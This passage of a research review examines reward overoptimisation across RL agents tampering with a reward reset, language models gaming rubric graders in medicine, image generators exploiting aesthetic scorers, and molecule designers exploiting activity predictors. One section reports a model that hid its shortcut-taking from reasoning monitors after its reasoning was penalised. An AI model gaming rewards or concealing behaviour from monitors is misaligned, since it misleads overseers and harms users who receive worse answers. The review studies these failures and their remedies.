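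With the reset available, turning normalisation off did not help. Agents solved the task in none of 40 runs without normalisation, compared with 2 of 40 with it. Without the reset, agents trained without normalisation solved the task in all 40 runs. Normalisation therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the failures.

Charging a small amount for each reset restored the task. These runs used slowly growing needs and normalisation.

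| Cost per reset | Runs solved | Share of steps spent resetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | 0% |

With a penalty of 0.01 per reset, the typical agent pressed the reset about 27 times per episode and lost 0.27, but still made a net gain. With a penalty of 0.1, the same behaviour would have lost 2.7, far more than the 0.75 it could gain. Agents still learned more slowly with the 0.1 penalty than with no reset action.

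The satisfaction signal helped when agents could not tamper with it. With normalisation and slowly growing needs, it raised the number of solved runs from 11 out of 20 to all 20, but adding the reset reduced that number to 1.

Metoyer used two simple tasks and one main PPO configuration, and did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration. Metoyer's agents changed the input to their reward, whereas the maths solvers exploited a scorer's judgements. The results show that a bounded reward isn't always safe in training, but not how often language models would fail in this way.

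The cap still meant that a smaller penalty could discourage the exploit. A penalty of 0.1 was enough because all the resets together could add at most 0.75 to the reward. With raw step scores, each empty step rated 0.98 would still add 0.88 after the same penalty.

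## Language-model graders that follow a rubric

Metoyer's agents farmed a bounded reward in small grid worlds. Rubric rewards allow a more realistic test of whether bounding a reward is enough to prevent exploitation, because developers use them to train language models on open-ended questions in fields such as medicine. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to one prompt. A second language model, the grader, marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

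*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a girl with chills, double vision and repeated pain at the inner corner of the eye. The rubric had nine criteria, weighted from 1 to 3. Naming the likely diagnosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, earned 3 points, and mentioning high-dose antibiotics earned 1. An answer that met every criterion except a 2-point reminder to seek medical care scored 18 out of 20, for a reward of 0.90.

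Each criterion works as a threshold, so an answer that has already mentioned antibiotics gains nothing by mentioning them again, and the total cannot exceed 1. But this limit removes the incentive to seek more reward only once the policy reaches it, and the policy can gain a lot of undeserved reward before then. The KL penalty adds little protection in the two main studies of this problem. Both set its coefficient to 0.01, which is far too low for the guarantee on bounded rewards to be useful.

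### Grader errors and rubric gaps

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a policy can exploit a rubric reward. Suppose a criterion asks for a drug's dose and its main side effect. If the answer gives only the dose and the grader passes it anyway, the grader has made an error that a better grader would avoid. If the answer gives both but also recommends three useless tests, and no criterion mentions unnecessary tests, the rubric has a gap, which a better grader would not fix.

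The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged the answers. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong grader agreed with it on 92% in both fields.

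Mahmoud and colleagues looked for grader errors by giving the panel the same rubrics as the training grader and checking for disagreements. They also had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubrics and once without, to find gaps in the rubrics.

### Credit for criteria that answers don't meet

Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The share also rose by about 25 points for two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, when they were trained on medicine with the weak grader.

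The upward trend is better evidence of exploitation than the level. A policy's answers vary from one sample to the next, so by chance some criteria will switch from unmet to wrongly marked as met. The strong grader also agreed with human experts about as well as the panel members did, so it may have been right in some of its disagreements with the panel.

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 rejected credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the grader accepted part of a requirement as the whole, for instance by passing an answer that met only one of two conditions. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or failed to support. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly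 the same.

The errors eventually hurt performance on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The policy trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316 by step 450, close to its peak of 0.319.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

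Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues devised a check that needs only the policy. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then measured how much the policy's probability of giving those answers fell when they removed the rubric. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric.

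With the weak grader, the difference stopped shrinking midway through training, roughly when the panel's score peaked. The weak grader's own score kept rising until the end or close to it. In all four runs, the correlation between the new measure and the panel's score was at least 0.91.

This check can detect when a policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not when the criteria themselves are wrong. With the strong grader, the difference kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubrics.

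### Higher scores for worse answers

In the medical run with the strong grader, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, whereas judges without them preferred the original on 78.4%. The same three models acted as judges both times. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
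| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They covered more of the relevant topics but also contained more padding, digressions and false claims.

A stronger grader reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. One judge's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

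The judges' instructions may have exaggerated the preference for the original model. The judges had to rate conciseness separately and rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. The scale for factual correctness also counted errors rather than the proportion of claims that were false, so a longer answer could score worse even if its claims were just as reliable. In the team's analysis of individual prompts, meeting more of the content criteria was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher proportion of them. Still, a patient who reads more false claims is worse off, and all three judges found the same pattern. The study used no human raters for this comparison and only one training run for each combination of field and grader.

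### Rubrics that mostly ask for more

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight went to criteria for what an answer should have, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, and only 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer could mislead.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given the criteria's weights, the first change added about 13 points out of 100 to the reward, and the second subtracted about 0.2. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 26% to 60%, and a policy can add them to almost any medical answer.

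Thresholding can make the imbalance worse. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require a particular fact and one that requires the answer to contain no false statements. An accurate answer with three of the facts earns 0.4. A longer answer with six facts and one error earns 0.6, and one with seven facts and five errors earns 0.7. The first error lowers the score by 0.1, but the other four don't lower it further because the answer has already failed that criterion. A penalty for each error would keep discouraging new ones.

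Capping the total reward would not have helped much here. At the end of the run, the policy met only about 43% of the rubric by weight, far below the maximum possible score of 1. A lower cap would have limited useful coverage as well as padding, because both raise the total.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria about what to avoid, or updating the rubrics during training, but they did not test these remedies. Their evidence about the cause is only correlational.

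### Why accuracy among the best answers matters

*Chasing the Tail* traces overoptimisation to a different weakness, the inability of scorers to tell an excellent answer from a merely very good one. Zhang and colleagues rank the reference policy's answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and suppose that the scorer puts them in a different order. Write q(u) for the true quality of the answer at position u in the scorer's order. Using that position as the reward, the best policy under a KL penalty has an average quality of

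∫ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

When β is 0.1, the top tenth of answers gets 63% of the total weight, and the bottom half gets less than 1%. The policy's KL divergence depends only on β, so it is the same whether the scorer orders the answers badly or perfectly.

The next table applies the formula to a perfect scorer and to two scorers that each put half the answers in reverse order. The reference policy has an average quality of 0.50.

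| β | KL divergence (nats) | Perfect order | Best half reversed | Worst half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Reversing the ranking of the best half of answers produces the familiar rise and fall in quality, while reversing the worst half does almost no harm once the policy has moved far enough from the reference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a scorer can guide training well if it ranks the best answers correctly, even when it scores most of the others incorrectly.

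This conclusion depends on the misjudged answers staying out of the top positions. Reversing the order of the worst half never places one of them above a good answer. A scorer that gives its highest score to word salad also misjudges a terrible answer, but by the same formula that mistake is disastrous. The policy is therefore most sensitive to errors among the answers that the scorer ranks highest, whatever their true quality.

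### Refining rubrics with strong answers

The reference policy rarely writes excellent answers, so Zhang and colleagues collected answers from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each prompt. The team scored the answers with this rubric, took the two highest-scoring answers, and asked GPT-4.1 to revise the rubric to distinguish them better. They then repeated the process with the new rubric.

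In the example of the girl with double vision, two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro tied at 18 out of 20 under the original rubric. The revised rubric added criteria for recommending urgent scans and for noting that other nerves might be affected. One answer then scored 25 out of 27 and the other 22.

The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. GPT-4.1, which did not see the rubrics, then compared the policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The table shows the results in medicine and how often each type of rubric picked the better of two answers on 1,000 training prompts. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and "great" ones came from Gemini 2.5 Pro or, in the diverse version, from a pool of 16 leading models.

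| Rubric | Win rate (%) | HealthBench score | Accuracy, stronger answers (%) | Accuracy, weaker answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7 | 0.300 | 40.3 | 66.2 |
| One good pair | 22.4 | 0.291 | 42.2 | 67.9 |
| One great pair | 26.5 | 0.316 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4 | 0.335 | 49.2 | 68.9 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 34.4 | 0.351 | 47.9 | 69.8 |

The comparison between one good pair and one great pair most directly supports the theory. The rubric refined with great answers was slightly less accurate on weaker answers and more accurate on stronger ones, and it produced the better policy. The last two rows fit the theory less well, since the diverse rubrics trained the best policy without being the most accurate on stronger answers. That difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance.

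Refinement also raised the win rate from 37.2% to 49.6% in finance and from 31.3% to 39.7% on general prompts. The initial rubrics did not clearly improve on older methods. In medicine, an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons of the policy's own answers reached a win rate of 26.8% and about the same HealthBench score as the initial rubric.

In longer runs, policies trained with the initial rubrics or with a single round of refinement peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with the repeatedly refined, diverse rubrics also declined, but much later in training, so refinement delayed overoptimisation without preventing it. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. The team chose this design to isolate the effect of refinement, but it means the win rates can't be used to detect errors in GPT-4.1's preferences.

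In these experiments, training on rubrics improved answers even according to a judge that did not see the rubrics, which is the opposite of what Mahmoud and colleagues found. The starting models may explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues began with a base model that won only 10.8% of medical comparisons, so it had a lot of room to improve by covering more of the relevant facts. Mahmoud and colleagues began with a model already trained to follow instructions. They also trained for five passes through the data instead of two, and told their judges to look closely for padding and false claims.

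Refining a rubric could even widen the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because looking for what one strong answer has that another lacks tends to add requirements for more content. The largest group of revisions, 17%, required explicit statements or justifications. Only 7% introduced penalties or prohibitions, and these came more often from comparing good answers than from comparing great ones.

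### What a cap discards

Capping deals with unreliable high scores by giving all the highest-scoring answers the same reward, whereas refinement is meant to rank those answers correctly. In the medical example, the revised scores are 0.93 and 0.81, so a cap at 0.80 would restore the tie that refinement broke.

The half-reversed scorers show when each approach is better. With a cap at the median score and a very small β, the policy samples evenly from the best half of the answers, as in the threshold limit described earlier, so its average quality is 0.75 regardless of the order within that half. Without the cap, quality approaches 1.00 if the order is right and 0.50 if it is reversed. If the order is random, quality averages 0.75 with or without the cap. A cap therefore raises quality when the scorer ranks the answers above the cap worse than chance, and lowers it when the scorer ranks them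 better than chance.

The accuracy figures for rubrics don't show which case applies, because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. If a fifth of the pairs of stronger answers were tied, an accuracy of 40.3% would mean that the initial rubric was right about half the time when it scored the two answers differently, so a cap would discard almost no useful information. With the same share of ties, 47.9% would mean being right 60% of the time, and a cap would discard useful information. Developers could measure this directly by calculating accuracy only on the pairs that the rubric scores differently. They should repeat the check after each refinement, since a cap that suited the old rubric may be too low for the new one. A cap is easier to justify for a scorer like Fu and colleagues', whose predicted preferences stopped tracking quality above about 0.8.

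### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Adding criteria about what to avoid would address the imbalance in rubrics, but a policy can sometimes escape a penalty by hiding the evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes this happening in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its final answer.

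During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model openly discussed fell only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

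Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the drop. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

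## Image generators trained on predicted human taste

Unlike the facts in a medical answer, the attractiveness of a picture can't be checked against a rubric, so developers often train image generators on models that predict human taste. The resulting exploits are easy to see. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists known biases of three popular scorers: HPSv2 favours reddish images, PickScore favours purple ones and ImageReward favours overexposed areas.

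### How a model scores a picture

Many of these scorers build on CLIP, a model that converts an image and a text into two lists of numbers. The more closely the lists align, the better the image matches the text.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) used both main types of scorer. The LAION aesthetic predictor scores the image without the prompt. It adds a small network to CLIP's image encoder and is trained on human ratings to score images from 1 to 10. HPSv2 and PickScore score the image and prompt together. Both were fine-tuned from the same large CLIP model on people's choices between two images for the same prompt.

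Taste is also a noisy target. Shen and colleagues cite annotator agreement rates of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for the HPSv2 data.

### Why the generator stops reading the prompt

If a scorer takes only the image as input, the same picture gets the highest score for every prompt. The factor exp(r/β) in the formula for the best policy therefore doesn't depend on the prompt. Only the reference policy makes the picture depend on the prompt, and the KL penalty determines how closely the best policy follows the reference.

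Suppose a user asks for a rabbit. Ordinary rabbit pictures score 5.5. A glowing landscape scores 8, but the reference policy would draw it only once in a billion tries. The best policy draws the landscape about three times in 10,000 when β is 0.2, and draws 72 landscapes for every rabbit when β is 0.1.

Clark and colleagues saw this kind of collapse with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. Because the scorer is a neural network, their method, DRaFT, can compute how each change to the generator's weights would change the score and adjust the weights accordingly, instead of using reinforcement learning. DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method. The prompts were the names of 45 common animals. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the generator kept producing nearly the same high-scoring image.

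Randomly switching off up to 95% of the scorer's internal units did not prevent the collapse. Adding a reward for differences between images made them more varied, but it also lowered their aesthetic scores and gave them an exaggerated style.

Giving a scorer the prompt helps, but a model can still exploit the scorer. When Clark and colleagues trained on CLIP's measure of prompt match alone, the match scores rose but image quality eventually fell. A model trained on a mixture of HPSv2, PickScore and the aesthetic predictor almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, compared with less than half the time for the original model. But the trained model sometimes drew elaborate pictures for prompts that specified simple ones.

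### KL penalties, early stopping and smaller weight changes

*PRDP* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a KL penalty could keep an image generator from ignoring the prompt. The method generates two images for a prompt and trains the policy so that the difference between their log-probability ratios, relative to the reference policy, equals the difference in their scores divided by β. This equality holds for the optimal policy.

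They trained Stable Diffusion on the aesthetic predictor with the same 45 animal names. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, ignored the prompts and produced similar images for all of them. PRDP did the same with β at 0.1, and reached higher aesthetic scores than DDPO. With β at 10, PRDP improved the aesthetic score and still drew the right animals. (Their code averages the log-probability ratio over 50 denoising steps, so these settings correspond to a β of at most 0.002 and 0.2 in the usual formula.) The difference is clear in sample images, and the images that matched their prompts better also scored higher on HPSv2 and PickScore, which were not used in training.

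Clark and colleagues compared three remedies for a model trained on HPSv2, using PickScore to estimate true quality. They tested a KL penalty applied only at the last denoising step, early stopping, and shrinking the weight changes from training, which moves the model partway back to the original. Shrinking worked best, and it needs only one training run, whereas each strength of KL penalty needs its own.

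PickScore is a weak check on HPSv2, however, because both were built from the same model and may share its mistakes. The two still differ somewhat, since training on PickScore raised the average HPSv2 score only from 0.270 to 0.287, about a fifth of the rise to 0.354 that came from training on HPSv2 itself. The remaining four fifths reflect both exploitation and real differences in what the two scorers reward, and these numbers can't separate them.

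### A ceiling on prompt match

Another way to keep images faithful to the user's prompt is to reward faithfulness directly. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) did this with a capped reward in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*. Their policy, Promptist, is a small language model that rewrites the prompt and leaves the image generator unchanged. For example, it appended "digital Art", an artist's name and other style words to "A rabbit is wearing a space suit".

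Let s be the CLIP similarity between the new image and the user's original prompt. The reward is

aesthetic score of the new image − aesthetic score of the original prompt's image + min(20s − 5.6, 0),

minus a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.2. The last term shown is zero whenever s is 0.28 or more, since 20 × 0.28 = 5.6. Below that level, each drop of 0.01 in similarity costs 0.2 points.

The next table applies the formula to four invented images, leaving out the KL penalty.

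| Image | Similarity | Aesthetic gain | Match term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, very close to the prompt | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attractive, close to the prompt | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Beautiful, loosely related | 0.25 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Striking, off the subject | 0.18 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |

The ceiling removes any reason to chase very high CLIP scores, which is sensible given what happened when Clark and colleagues trained on CLIP alone. But the aesthetic term has no ceiling, so above a CLIP similarity of 0.28 it is the only source of further reward, and departures from the prompt that CLIP fails to detect go unpenalized. Below 0.28, a worse match can still increase the total reward if the aesthetic score rises by more than one point for every 0.05 of similarity lost. Hao and colleagues found that very long rewrites occasionally led to pleasing but misleading images, especially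 when the user's prompt was short. They responded by randomly varying the maximum rewrite length between 15 and 75 tokens during training.

Their measurements on prompts from real users suggest that the policy rarely had the chance to exploit the flat region:

| Prompt | Aesthetic score | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 5.47 | 0.28 |
| Improved by hand | 5.87 | 0.26 |
| Rewritten, before reinforcement learning | 6.15 | 0.25 |
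| Rewritten, after reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 0.26 |

The policy first learned to imitate prompts written by people, and this stage produced most of the aesthetic gain and all of the loss in similarity. After this stage, the average image scored below the ceiling, so the match term still applied, and reinforcement learning improved both scores slightly. A longer run or a weaker KL penalty would have been a harder test.

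Both columns come from the scorers used in training. Three human annotators also generally preferred the images from rewritten prompts, but they judged how pleasing the images were, so their votes are weak evidence of whether the images still showed what the user wanted.

### Training on the worst images

Promptist's developers chose 0.28 by looking at the typical range of CLIP scores. Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, calculate the threshold instead. Their aim is to raise the average score of the worst 20% of images, while a KL penalty with coefficient α keeps the model near the original. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary training with the reward

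min(r − t, 0) / 0.2,

which rises until the score r reaches a threshold t and then stays flat. Promptist's match term has the same shape, with a steeper slope. The right t is the one that maximises

t + α log E[exp(min(r − t, 0) / (0.2α))],

where the average is over images from the original model. This has a single peak, so developers can find it from one batch of scored images before training begins. At the peak, exactly 20% of the fully trained model's images score below t. For example, if the original scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and α is 1, the threshold falls at about the 70th percentile. Training would then cut the share of images below it from 70% to 20%.

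Developers fix the threshold in advance, so unlike the moving clip in Fu and colleagues' chatbot runs, it can't rise with the policy's scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the scorer, giving each kind of training 82 GPU hours.

| Measure | Original | Ordinary training | Tail-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, average | 0.271 | 0.852 | 0.850 |
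| ImageReward, worst 20% | −1.147 | −0.370 | −0.306 |
| CLIP match | 0.276 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| HPSv2 | 0.255 | 0.278 | 0.280 |
| Diversity | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.289 |

On CLIP and HPSv2, which were not used in training, tail-aware training beat ordinary training by 0.002 each, less than the stated error of at least 0.003. The gain among the worst images is about as large as the errors on the two figures combined, and diversity fell further. Ordinary training showed no loss on the held-out scorers, so there was little visible exploitation for the threshold to prevent. Every measure in the table also comes from a learned model. The results support the method as a way to raise the worst scores without lowering the average, but not yet as a defence against exploitation.

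### Subtracting the score for an unwanted description

A threshold limits how much a biased score can pay. Shen and colleagues instead try to cancel the bias. Their method, SRPO, scores each image twice, once with words for a wanted quality added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted one. The reward is the difference:

score(image, wanted words + prompt) − score(image, unwanted words + prompt).

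Suppose an image scores 0.30 with "realistic" and 0.27 with an unwanted style, and a red tint would add 0.04 to both. The tint would raise the ordinary reward from 0.30 to 0.34 but leave the difference at 0.03. The subtraction removes only biases that affect both scores equally, and it also removes any real merit that raises both equally, so the choice of words largely determines what the generator learns. The words also need to be common in the scorer's training data. "Painting", the most common style word in that data, worked best, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" led to grid-like marks.

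SRPO also changes which stages of image generation the training affects. Early denoising steps set the broad layout, and late ones refine colour and texture. Shen and colleagues asked people to pick the most over-processed or least detailed of three images, and people picked images produced after training on only the late steps far more often than those produced after training on the early ones. Their training procedure, Direct-Align, therefore covers the early steps and gives the late ones less weight.

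The researchers trained FLUX.1-dev, a strong open image generator, on HPSv2.1 with five methods. For each of 500 prompts, five annotators rated the images on a four-level scale. The last two columns give the share of "excellent" ratings.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward | PickScore | Realism (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.289 | 1.115 | 22.67 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 1.195 | 22.98 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
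| DRaFT | 0.296 | 1.178 | 22.93 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 1.218 | 22.80 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align, ordinary reward | 0.294 | 1.223 | 23.03 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 1.118 | 23.04 | 38.9 | 29.4 |

The four methods with an ordinary reward raised the training score and both held-out scores, yet people gave all four fewer excellent ratings overall than the original model. DRaFT's drop is small enough to be chance, but ReFL's is not. SRPO's HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores were almost unchanged from the original model's, but its share of excellent ratings rose more than fivefold. Its PickScore was level with that of Direct-Align, which people rated far lower. A developer who relied on the held-out scorers would have approved four models that people liked no better than the original, and could easily have overlooked SRPO, which people preferred.

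The comparison with Direct-Align also indicates that the relative reward, rather than the choice of denoising steps, produced most of the improvement. But the team designed SRPO partly to improve realism, and they also trained the annotators and wrote the rating criteria. People who wanted illustrations might have rated the models differently.

For scorers that don't read text, Shen and colleagues propose adding a little noise to each image and using the difference between its scores with and without the noise. Their evidence for this version is a set of sample pictures.

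### Rewarding wins instead of scores

*Pref-GRPO*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, also uses relative rewards, but it compares different images generated from the same prompt. It replaces each image's score with its win rate within the group, because GRPO's normalisation enlarges tiny differences in score. The method used groups of eight, so if the judge ranks the images consistently, the best one ends up 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, however far ahead it is. With raw scores, one extreme image could reach 2.6 standard deviations. Win rates therefore limit the reward for an exaggerated exploit, but dark images still earn higher rewards if the judge is biased towards them.

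Comparing images only with others for the same prompt also seems to help keep training stable. Deng and colleagues found that DDPO became unstable, even with 45 prompts, when they normalised rewards across all prompts instead of within each prompt.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts. They measured prompt match with their own benchmark of 600 prompts, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks each image against one to five specific requirements. The other three columns show scores from scorers that none of the training runs used.

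| Training reward | Prompt match (%) | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 1.27 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 1.34 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.8 | 1.30 | 22.61 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 1.38 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| Pairwise wins | 69.5 | 1.44 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

The pairwise method led on every measure and gained most on rendering text and on prompts that require logical reasoning. On T2I-CompBench, an outside benchmark, its lead over UnifiedReward shrank from 5.8 points to 1.7. The pairwise judge was also a different model from the scorers in the other runs, so some of the gain may come from a better judge rather than from comparing pairs.

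These figures all come from automated judges, and the other rows show that such judges can miss obvious visual flaws. Training on HPSv2 made the images oversaturated, yet all three held-out scorers rated them above the original model's images. Only the itemised check of prompt match fell. Training on UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark, yet every measure in the table rose.

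## Molecule designers trained on predicted drug activity

Chemists have to make and test a molecule to find out whether it blocks a protein, which is too slow and expensive for the thousands of candidates that a design program evaluates. Developers therefore fit a predictor to past laboratory results and search for molecules that it scores highly. The search can exploit this predictor much as a chatbot exploits a reward model. Exploitation is harder to prove here because predictors trained on a few hundred molecules often give conflicting results even for ordinary ones.

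### How a program designs a molecule

Many programs write molecules as text, such as C1=CC=CC=C1 for benzene in the SMILES notation. *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers* (Ghugare, Miret and colleagues, 2023) describes how reinforcement learning works with such strings. The policy first learns to continue strings from a database of drug-like molecules. It then writes new molecules one symbol at a time and receives a reward only when a molecule is complete.

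The predictor often receives a fingerprint instead of the text. The fingerprint is a list of one or two thousand ones and zeros that record which small groups of atoms the molecule contains. One popular predictor is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classify the molecule as active or inactive against a target protein. The score is the share of trees that classify it as active. Because the fingerprint mostly records small groups of atoms, a molecule can contain the right groups for a high score and still be unstable or impossible to make.

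### Control predictors

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, tested whether molecules that score highly on one predictor also score highly on others. They took laboratory results for three drug targets from the public database ChEMBL and split the molecules for each target into two halves with the same proportion of active ones. They trained one random forest on the first half and used its score to guide the search. They also trained a "model control" on the same half with a different random seed, and a "data control" on the other half.

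The three predictors had similar accuracy, so a molecule that is really active should tend to score well with all of them. If the model control scores it much lower, the search may have found a quirk of one forest. If only the data control scores it much lower, the quirk may come from the half of the data that the other two were trained on.

Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times each on every target. The first, a genetic algorithm, mutated and recombined molecules. The second repeatedly fine-tuned a neural network on its own best molecules, and the third moved a swarm of search points through a numerical encoding of molecules. In every case the optimised score rose and both control scores lagged behind it. The data control lagged further and sometimes fell while the optimised score was still rising. The designed molecules also came to resemble the first half of the data more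 than the second. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the study, adds that many high-scoring molecules contained reactive groups or long chains that chemists could not realistically make.

Renz and colleagues recommended stopping the search when the control scores stop rising. Gao and colleagues similarly used a gold scorer to find the peak in true quality, but a control predictor is no more accurate than the predictor it checks. Training the control predictor also takes data that could have improved the optimised predictor.

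### Predictors that disagreed before the search began

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, questioned whether the gap between the scores showed exploitation. If two predictors are equally good and make independent errors, the molecules at the top of one predictor's list owe part of their position to luck, so the other predictor will score them lower on average. This would happen even with a list of existing molecules that no program had designed.

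The datasets left a lot of room for such errors:

| Target | Molecules | Active molecules | Active molecules in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGFR | 842 | 40 | 20 |
| JAK2 | 667 | 140 | 70 |
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 | about 30 |

Langevin and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset before training any predictors, then split the rest as Renz and colleagues had. Few of the molecules they set aside scored highly, so they added about ten times as many close relatives, made by swapping the groups attached to certain rings. They didn't need to know whether these relatives were active, because they were only comparing the predictors with one another.

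The predictors already disagreed on these molecules. The average difference between the optimised score and the data control score grew with the optimised score and reached about 0.3 among the highest-scoring molecules. For EGFR, the top molecules had optimised scores of 0.5 to 0.6 but data control scores below 0.2. A search that found more molecules of the same kind would therefore produce a large gap between the scores without exploiting anything new.

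To see whether this could account for the whole gap, the team estimated what the control scores should be if the designed molecules behaved like the ones set aside. They divided the range of optimised scores into 25 bins. For each designed molecule, they drew ten control scores from the set-aside molecules in the same bin, then used all the draws to find the range that should contain 95% of control scores. The control scores from the searches never fell below this range. For EGFR and DRD2, the designed molecules' resemblance to the first half of the data could also be explained without exploitation, because the highest-scoring set-aside molecules already resembled that half more.

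This shows that the gap could arise without exploitation, but it doesn't rule exploitation out, as Langevin and colleagues acknowledge. The test is also lenient, because it compares the average score of many designed molecules with a 95% range for individual molecules. For example, if ordinary molecules with a certain optimised score have control scores from 0.05 to 0.45, with an average of 0.20, designed molecules averaging 0.08 would pass despite scoring much worse than expected. Where a search pushed the optimised score above any in the set-aside data, there were no ordinary molecules to compare with.

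### What changed with better-matched predictors

Langevin and colleagues then built two tasks in which the predictors agreed from the start. For JAK2 they kept the data but changed the random forests, using 200 trees instead of 100 and requiring at least three training molecules at the end of each branch instead of one. This makes it harder for a tree to memorise individual molecules.

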